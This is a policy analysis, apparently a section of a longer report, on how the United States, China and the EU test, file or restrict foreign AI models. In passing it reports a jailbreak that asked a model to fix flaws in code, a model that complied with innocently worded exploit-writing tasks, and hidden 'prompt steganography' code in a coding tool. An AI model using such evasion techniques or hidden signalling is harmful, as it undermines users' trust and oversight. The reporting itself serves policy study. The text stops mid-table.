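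Companies on both sides have money at stake. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was a "cage fight" and mostly about market power. By that account, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese competitors, and Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, led the resistance. OpenAI's later signature suggests that its position was less fixed than this account implies.

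The United States is also starting to judge testing laboratories by their country of origin. The Federal Communications Commission planned a vote on 29 October 2026 to bar all Chinese laboratories from testing phones, computers and other electronics for the American market, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. Chinese laboratories tested 82% of American electronics in 2025. These products have had clear standards and measurable limits for decades, which AI models lack. If Washington will not accept a Chinese laboratory's tests of a phone's radio emissions, it is unlikely to accept one's tests of a model's safeguards. Any scheme of mutual recognition between the two countries would have to account for this distrust.

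### No general ban so far

The administration has repeatedly considered going further. In 2025 the Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models under its supply-chain powers but dropped them because some officials feared they would slow innovation, according to Axios reporting cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models*. In the summer of 2026 senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. After industry protests, the White House turned to making American models more competitive.

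By November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, three people told Reuters in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, published by The Straits Times. Companies such as Airbnb would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. Unless companies also had to link to a test, customers would learn from the label where a model came from but not how good it was. GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models of 2025 would carry the same label despite their very different results on hijacking.

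A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese models, but it does not restrict who uses the existing ones.

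On 20 November the chairmen of the two House committees proposed extending the exclusion of DeepSeek from federal systems and federal contract work to all Chinese models. They also want critical infrastructure operators to remove such models from sensitive functions, and they want to stop cities and states from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak. These recommendations are not binding. In early December 2026 an American company with no federal contracts could still use any Chinese model, whether or not CAISI had tested it.

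## China's approval of AI services before release

A provider may offer a chatbot to the Chinese public only after filing the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials normally test the model with questions before they accept the filing. Most of the tests concern the model's answers about politics and society, and the current national standard sets no pass mark for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. One American company, Apple, has completed the filing, for a service that it adapted to China and linked to Alibaba's Qwen models. ChatGPT and Claude are not available in China, although people there reach Claude through intermediaries.

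### From filing to release

The duty to file comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which seven national authorities issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the regulations do not define. Pi, Li and Singh found in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) that in practice the phrase covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and APIs, wherever the developer is based. The Measures do not cover research and use inside an organisation, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026).

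Much of the procedure is unwritten. Bit Wise reconstructed it in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. The lawyers sometimes contradicted each other, and some details have probably changed since.

A provider usually starts by registering its algorithm online, which is largely a formality. It submits its business licence, the name of a responsible employee, a security self-assessment and a description of the product. If the product is open to the public, a second and much harder filing follows for the model itself. For this the provider hands over five documents:

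- a longer security self-assessment
- the service agreement with users
- the rules it gave to the people who labelled its training data
- its list of blocked keywords
- the questions it used to test the model

The provider also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, so that officials, or agencies working for them, can question the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the provider adjusts the model and they test it again. Once they are satisfied, the service gets a filing number and appears on a public list.

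An app that only calls a model already on the list needs only to register with the local office, and must then display the model's name and number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing, up from 190 in August 2024, and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Nobody outside the government knows how many applicants gave up, because the regulator publishes only successes. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, though it can spend a long time adjusting its model and reapplying.

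Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Zhang's description fits the first, easy registration, but Sheehan's seems closer for a public chatbot. Pi and colleagues report that a company without a filing may be unable to launch its service or may have to take it down, and can face fines or, in extreme cases, criminal charges. But local governments also want AI firms to succeed, and Shenzhen pays up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

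A Chinese filing number has limited use for other countries. The public list shows the provider, the product and its purpose, but no test results. The Measures cover services offered in mainland China, so weights downloaded in Brazil may differ from the version that officials tested, or may have been released before any filing. Even in China, a filing seems to cover a service through several versions of its model. DeepSeek had only two entries in the algorithm register in November 2025, and the first dated from June 2024, seven months before the release that made the company famous. Providers must report changes to their filed information within ten working days, but after a major update, the national standard leaves it to the provider to carry out the new safety assessment.

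### The pass marks

That standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but Pi and colleagues describe it as the benchmark providers have to meet in practice. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full text. The organisations that drafted the standard included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, whose own services are tested against it.

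| What the assessor samples | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Place in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | not fixed | at most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | main text |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | at least 96% acceptable | Appendix B |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | at least 98% acceptable | Appendix B |
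| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | at least 90% acceptable | main text, with the method in Appendix B |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused | Appendix B |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | at most 5% refused | Appendix B |

The pass marks sometimes given as the core of the Chinese test, 96% for training data and 95% for refusals, are accurate but incomplete. The 96% applies only to the manual check of the data. Both figures come from an appendix headed "for reference", while the lower pass mark of 90% for answers is in the main text.

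The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a provider from passing by having its model refuse anything about Chinese politics. The questions the model must answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so it has to discuss these subjects while staying within the censor's limits.

The samples are small enough for a model to pass by luck. A model may answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass, so one with a true refusal rate of 93% would pass about one time in ten, and a provider that fails can try again. A bigger problem is that the provider writes the question bank from which the assessor draws the sample, so it can train the model on the questions beforehand. Officials also question the model themselves through test accounts, which partly offsets this. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify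 such detailed submissions, and CSET's editors question how far anyone can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so fast.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

"Acceptable" in the table means free of the risks listed in another appendix. For answers there are 31 of these:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography |
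| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health |
| Failures in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless answers |

The questions that a model should refuse have to cover only the first two groups. The dangers in these groups are mainly political and social, although they include the promotion of terrorism and violence.

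The 31 risks do not include helping with a cyberattack, helping with a biological weapon or escaping human control. A catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit could cover instructions for a weapon, but a model's refusal to answer a blunt question shows little about how much it could help a skilled attacker who words the request differently. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks when they were worded innocently, and that would probably not lower its score in this review.

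The standard requires providers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors and to monitor user input for injection attacks, which overlaps with CAISI's interest in hijacking. But the assessor only checks that the provider has methods and records for this, and the standard doesn't specify any attacks that the model must withstand.

By late 2026, the filing system still included little testing for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) described the existing assessments and monitoring as a foundation that "could be extended" to severe, system-level threats, which implies that they did not yet cover such threats. In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued opinions on AI agents. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) explains that these opinions direct regulators in sensitive sectors to decide where companies may use agents, and to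 apply filing, testing and product recalls. This could lead to tests of what a system does as well as what it says. However, regulators still have to turn the opinions into duties for providers, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) judged in October that the Chinese regime did not cover agents at all. China had also not yet passed the general AI law that had been in its government's legislative plan since 2023.

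### Apple's way in

Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China* in the state newspaper Global Times. A week later, the Cyberspace Administration published its first list of AI services made for phones. The seven entries were from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

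Apple had rebuilt its AI features on Google's Gemini models, but the version China approved uses Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. Apple also trained its own model for China with Alibaba's support, three people told Reuters in *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, published by The Indian Express. That would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model there. Reuters could not establish how the work is divided between Apple's model and the Chinese ones.

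So China has approved an American company's model only in a narrow sense. The approval does not cover the models that Americans use, and it came slowly. Apple announced the features in 2024, though its own change of models may explain part of the delay. In October 2026 the industry ministry also approved Alibaba's models for use on Apple devices, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. Developers received a test version for iPhones on 4 November. Versions for iPads and Macs followed on 17 November, after another registration in Shanghai. These versions lacked the new Siri AI and used Qwen in place of ChatGPT, which Apple uses in other countries, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國行iPad和Mac新增「Apple智能」功能* (2026). As of 2 December, the public release was still scheduled for that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China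 scheduled for December public release* (2026).

Providers also have duties after approval. The national standard requires the provider of a model that runs on a phone to screen its output on the device with tools such as a keyword library, keep safety logs, and update the keywords when the phone is online. BGR's 2025 article *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* described a plan for Alibaba to supply such a screening layer on top of Apple's models, to remove material the government objects to. Most foreign companies would find it simpler to build on a Chinese model that is already on the list, since they would then need only the local registration.

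### Claude by proxy and the warning about Claude Code

Claude's absence from the list is no evidence of how Chinese officials would judge it. Expert Insights' *Anthropic and China Clash Over Reported Security Risks in Claude Code* explains that Anthropic has never launched in China, for national security reasons, and that people there use its products through virtual private networks and resellers. Neither government's tests cover this trade in a service that China has not approved and Anthropic has not agreed to supply there.

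The trade can be large. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a letter of distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day. A busy person could easily reach that number, so the volume from a single account would not have revealed the operation.

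Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, contained hidden code that, according to security researchers, detected whether a user was in China or connected to a Chinese AI laboratory. A researcher who goes by Thereallo said the tool covertly sent user data and used "prompt steganography", which hides a signal in ordinary-looking text.

In early July Alibaba put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and barred its staff from using it from 10 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. Alibaba told them to switch to Qoder, its own coding tool. These reports rely on unnamed insiders, and Alibaba had not publicly confirmed the ban when The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026) appeared. On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database warned that several versions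 of Claude Code contained "security backdoor vulnerabilities", according to eWeek's *China’s Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026). Anthropic replied that the code was an "experiment" to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the company had removed it.

Anthropic explained its motive but did not dispute that the code was there. "Backdoor" may still be the wrong word, since it usually means a hidden way to get into or control a system, and the researchers described a hidden way to identify users. A company would have good reason to object to either in a tool that reads its source code. Alibaba also had other reasons for a ban, since it sells a competing tool and Anthropic had accused it of distillation a few weeks earlier.

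The hidden code was in the software around the model, not in the model's weights. The same was true of the flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app that the American order cited. A rating based on Claude's answers to questions would have missed the hidden code, which an outside researcher found by examining the tool. To catch such problems, a rating body would have to inspect each new version of the software as well as the model.

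### Can China object to entry tests abroad?

China requires an assessment of every public AI service before release, whether the developer is Chinese or foreign. A government that wants to test Chinese models before admitting them therefore has a sound argument from reciprocity, to the extent that China can hardly call such a requirement illegitimate in itself.

But China complained that the American order against DeepSeek was discriminatory. On paper, Apple and Huawei went through the same Chinese procedure, whereas DeepSeek had no test to pass. China can consistently defend its own filing system while objecting to that order, but it could not make the same objection to a test that American models also had to take. China's filing system is therefore a much better argument for testing every model than for excluding models by origin.

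China could also reply that accepting a content test does not mean agreeing to a safety test. A content test checks whether a model's answers comply with the host country's rules on speech. Those rules differ between countries, and a provider can satisfy them with a filter or a special version, as Apple has done. A safety test measures what a model can do, such as breaking into a network, and a rival government may learn something about the exporting state's own capabilities from the result. The United States could use the same distinction to reject Chinese censorship while insisting on tests for biological risk.

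The two kinds of test overlap in practice. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a translation of the 2024 forerunner of the Chinese standard, notes that some of the risks it covers, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to Chinese censorship. American testing also mixes the two, since CAISI has measured how often Chinese models repeat Communist Party narratives. If such a score decided whether a model could enter the American market, the United States would be running its own content test and could no longer answer Chinese objections by saying that its tests are only about safety. An importing state that wants to give that answer should separately publish its findings on political slant, which buyers may well want to know, and keep them out of the decision on entry.

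## European Union rules for models made elsewhere

The European Union gets most of its advanced AI models from the two rivals. In October 2026 a leading German technology company announced that it was dropping Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, for Chinese open models, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The Union's AI Act does not single out any country of origin, unlike the American order against DeepSeek. China questions chatbots before their release, but the Union lets a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou offer Europeans a general-purpose model without a rating or an official test. The developer has to document the model and, if it is powerful enough, test it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine models after their release by demanding this evidence, and it can fine the developer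 or order the model off the market.

### What a foreign developer owes

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies when a system runs abroad but its output is used in the Union. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* explains that this second rule is meant to stop companies from moving their AI work to a foreign entity and importing only the results. If a European firm's Chinese subsidiary uses a local chatbot and the parent company uses what the chatbot writes, the subsidiary could come under the Act.

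The Act treats models and systems separately. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The duties depend on the model's licence and on whether it poses "systemic risk", which covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control:

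| Duty of the model's provider | Closed model | Open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Policy on respecting copyright | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of the training content | yes | yes | yes |
| Representative in the Union, if the provider is foreign | yes | no | yes |
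| Tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security | no | no | yes |

A foreign provider must appoint the representative in writing before it places the model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can then send its questions to an address in the Union. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, according to *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. This could give the AI Office a source of information about the developer, but the developer pays the representative and controls what it sees.

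The exemption for open models applies only if the licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and the weights are public. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence with commercial conditions like those for Moonshot's Kimi K3 does not qualify, so Moonshot probably has to provide the full documentation and appoint a representative. Exempt providers do not need a representative, so the AI Office may have nobody in the Union to contact about their models.

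A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption altogether, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is six times the model's active parameters times the number of tokens (word pieces) in its training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed governments in early 2025. That gives 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold.

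Developers who train efficiently can therefore build a strong model without triggering the presumption, and Chinese developers have good reason to train efficiently because they are short of chips. The Commission can also place a model in the upper tier because of its capabilities or number of users. To do that, it needs evidence about what the model can do. A developer below the threshold does not have to supply test results, so the Commission would have to rely on its own tests or other people's.

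### Importers, CE marks and notified bodies

The Act's rules for high-risk systems resemble ordinary product law and give importers a formal role. High-risk systems include those for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and policing, and safety components in products such as lifts or medical devices. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but the standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

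Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to Union law. For most sensitive uses, the provider carries out this conformity assessment itself. The exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which may need a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has approved. Their makers can often avoid this by following official European standards in full. For AI inside a regulated product, the maker follows the procedure in that product's own law. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding AI does not by itself oblige the maker to hire an outside assessor.

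A CE mark on a Chinese or American recruitment tool will therefore usually mean that the company examined its own product. European buyers have long accepted this for toys and electronics, where anyone can repeat a standard test in a laboratory. AI has no agreed tests yet, so a suspicious buyer will learn much less from the mark. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, by Jacobs, Kuch and Deu, also finds that the risk classes borrowed from product law do not properly account for risks specific to AI, and questions whether several of the borrowed procedures suit AI systems at all.

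Under the Act, an importer is a company in the Union that sells a system under a foreign maker's name. It must verify that the maker has done the conformity assessment, written the documentation, attached the CE mark and appointed a representative, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 23*. It must also name itself on the product or its papers, report risks and keep records for ten years, according to *Article 23 obligations of importers*. A distributor further down the chain must check that the mark and documents are present. Neither has to test how the system behaves. But a company that puts its own name on a foreign system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, which partly addresses the American committees' worry about renamed Chinese models.

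The amendments also gave the AI Office a certifying role. If one company makes both the model and a high-risk system built on it, and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment before the system goes on sale. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, which act on the Commission's behalf and charge the provider. This is the closest the Union comes to having a public rating body for foreign AI. The role covers few systems because it excludes AI in regulated products, and among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems ever need an outside assessor.

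The European Commission's *Article 39* allows bodies in a country "with which the Union has concluded an agreement" to do the work of notified bodies if they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement, a laboratory in California or Shanghai could assess a system for the European market. The Union has agreements with the United States, Japan and several other countries for goods such as telecoms equipment, but none appears to cover the AI Act, and it has no general agreement of this kind with China. There has been little pressure to negotiate one while the high-risk rules are postponed. Unless an agreement exists by the time those rules apply, an American or Chinese maker that needs an outside assessment will have to go to a European body.

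The postponement also favours companies that enter the market early. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type without new certification until the design changes significantly. The exemption may therefore be of little use for AI products that change every few months. For systems meant for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030.

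### The first months of enforcement

The postponement did not affect general-purpose models. Their providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can request information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical discussions with providers first and use these powers if discussions fail.

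Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine may be hard to collect from a developer with no office or assets in the Union. Withdrawing a model from the market could disrupt a hosted service but would do little about weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

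Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta had refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. Companies that do not sign have to prove by other means that they comply. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American firms to sign. Chinese developers may see little benefit in signing because many of them publish their weights, and those who qualify for the open-model exemption have less to document.

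The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten makers of the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 companies received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients, but did not name the Chinese firms or say which questions they got.

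The safety and copyright requests had little in common. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the safety requests as covering security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. A Chinese developer that received only a copyright request has not had to show anything about how dangerous its model is. The requests are binding but do not mean that a company has broken the law, and the Commission was still reviewing the answers in October. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

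Virkkunen also said that models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to evaluate, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work. If the guidance leads evaluators to use comparable methods, it could be a first step toward the agreed tests that certification needs.

European scientists are already examining Chinese models outside this legal procedure. LB.ua, citing Politico, reported in October that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, was comparing the capabilities, limits and risks of Chinese open-weight models with those of American and European ones. ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, was also testing several Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre runs the Chinese models on its own secure machines and has not negotiated special access with the developers. ENISA, by contrast, got its access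 to the leading American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could presumably withdraw it.

These tests are research, and no score determines whether a model may stay on the market. The Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation of any Chinese model under the Act. However, the two bodies are due to build a joint platform for testing AI. Because the platform would include American models, the Chinese government would find its results harder to dismiss than CAISI's, although the US government might welcome them less.

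Staffing may be the tighter limit. The AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, in a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

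### Italy's order against DeepSeek

The best-known European action against a Chinese model predates these powers and relied on data protection law rather than the AI Act. In late January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority rejected this because the Union's data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the Union. It ordered the companies to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

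The Italian order did not depend on testing the model, because the problem was DeepSeek's hosted service rather than the weights. The same was true of most grounds of the later American order. But the Italian order concerned how DeepSeek handled personal data, which the company could change, rather than where the company is.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in a second Italian case. Italy's competition authority, which also protects consumers, objected that the service did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. The Chinese developer had at first denied that European law applied to it, but it was willing to settle when the demand was specific and easy to meet.

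### A Chinese model inside a European product

A hypothetical case illustrates how responsibility is divided. A company in Munich downloads Z.ai's GLM-5.2, adapts it with its own data and sells it as recruitment software that ranks job applicants.

Z.ai is the model's provider. If the licence counts as open and the model is not in the upper tier, Z.ai needs only a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. In the American tests, GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so the Commission would have grounds to place it in the upper tier, and Z.ai would then have all the duties in the table above. Z.ai could try to avoid these duties by clearly barring use of the model in the Union. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the European market then counts as the model's provider. The duties would pass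 to the Munich company, which knows much less about how the model was trained.

No one counts as the importer of the weights under the Act, because its duties for importers and distributors apply to high-risk systems, and a file of weights on Hugging Face is a model rather than a system. No one has to check the model's documentation when it is downloaded across the border.

The Munich company would become the provider of a new model only if adapting the original took more than about a third of the computing power used to train it. For a model the size of DeepSeek V3, that would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, eleven times the amount at which a model counts as general-purpose. Ordinary adaptation uses far less, so Z.ai remains answerable for the model, even if the adaptation has changed its behaviour.

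For the recruitment software, the Munich company is the provider, and from December 2027 it has to assess the system, document it and attach the CE mark. To do this, it needs information about GLM-5.2 that only Z.ai has. The Act requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. It exempts those who publish free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking the rule. Formally, then, Z.ai needs a contract with every company that builds its free model into a high-risk product. A developer in Beijing seems unlikely to be able or willing to sign contracts with companies it has never heard of.

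If Z.ai does not cooperate, the Munich company has to work from public documents, which can be difficult. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify EmoPy, an open-source system for recognising emotions in faces, whose developers no longer maintained it. They chose it partly because its code was short and well documented, and some of the original developers answered their questions. They still found the process slow, and the lack of an active team held them back. GLM-5.2 is vastly larger, and its training data is not public.

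The employer that buys the software must also follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the rankings and tell applicants that it uses such a system. If the software treated some applicants unfairly, a German authority would start with the employer and the Munich company. The AI Office would not supervise this system, because it does so only when the same company or group makes both the system and the model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. The Munich company could filter the model's answers, retrain the model or switch to another one, but it could not make Z.ai repair the model. It could put CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 in its file as supporting evidence, but they would have no official standing in the Union, and they describe the model that Z.ai released rather than the version that ranks applicants.

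## When exporting states hold back their own models

The Munich company can at least keep its copy of GLM-5.2. A company that relies on a hosted model can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026 when the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two strongest models. In October China proposed export licences for the core technology of its leading models. Both governments also promote AI exports, which bring revenue and influence. A developer therefore has reason to accept a foreign rating only if the extra sales outweigh the risk of what the test might reveal and the damage from a bad result. For models that anyone can download, the extra sales are often too small.

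### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for exports that the general rules might allow. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to Fable or Mythos to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

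The department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the second power against all foreigners worldwide. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department the power that it assumed in the letter it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

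The letter did not explain the threat in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the concerns came from Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

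Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check the company's account. Even so, the suspension shows that good test results do not guarantee that a model will stay on the market. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. But the government had not set a threshold for how serious a jailbreak must be to require a model's withdrawal, so Anthropic had no standard it could show it had met.

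The department lifted the licence requirement in stages. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

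In exchange, Anthropic agreed to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on future model releases. Baran notes that the department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The company also promised to let federal authorities test its leading models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale, if the government adopted it, could provide the threshold that was missing in June.

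According to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*, only approved organisations could use Mythos 5 in early July, even though it no longer needed an export licence, and Anthropic was working with the government to widen the group. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Tech Policy Press described the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which American officials decide which models the public may use. An importing state could therefore be unable to buy a model even if it is satisfied that the model is safe.

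### China's draft export list

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. Six of the 23 would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. The bans would cover models that companies train on China's "core data" and offer as a service, as well as certain tools for generating malicious code.

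Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator uses this term for information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. The draft exempts a model if the important data is lawfully available to the public, or if it makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it.

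A separate entry would restrict the core technology of leading models, including their weights, source code and architecture. A model comes under this entry if it meets any one of three thresholds, as Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
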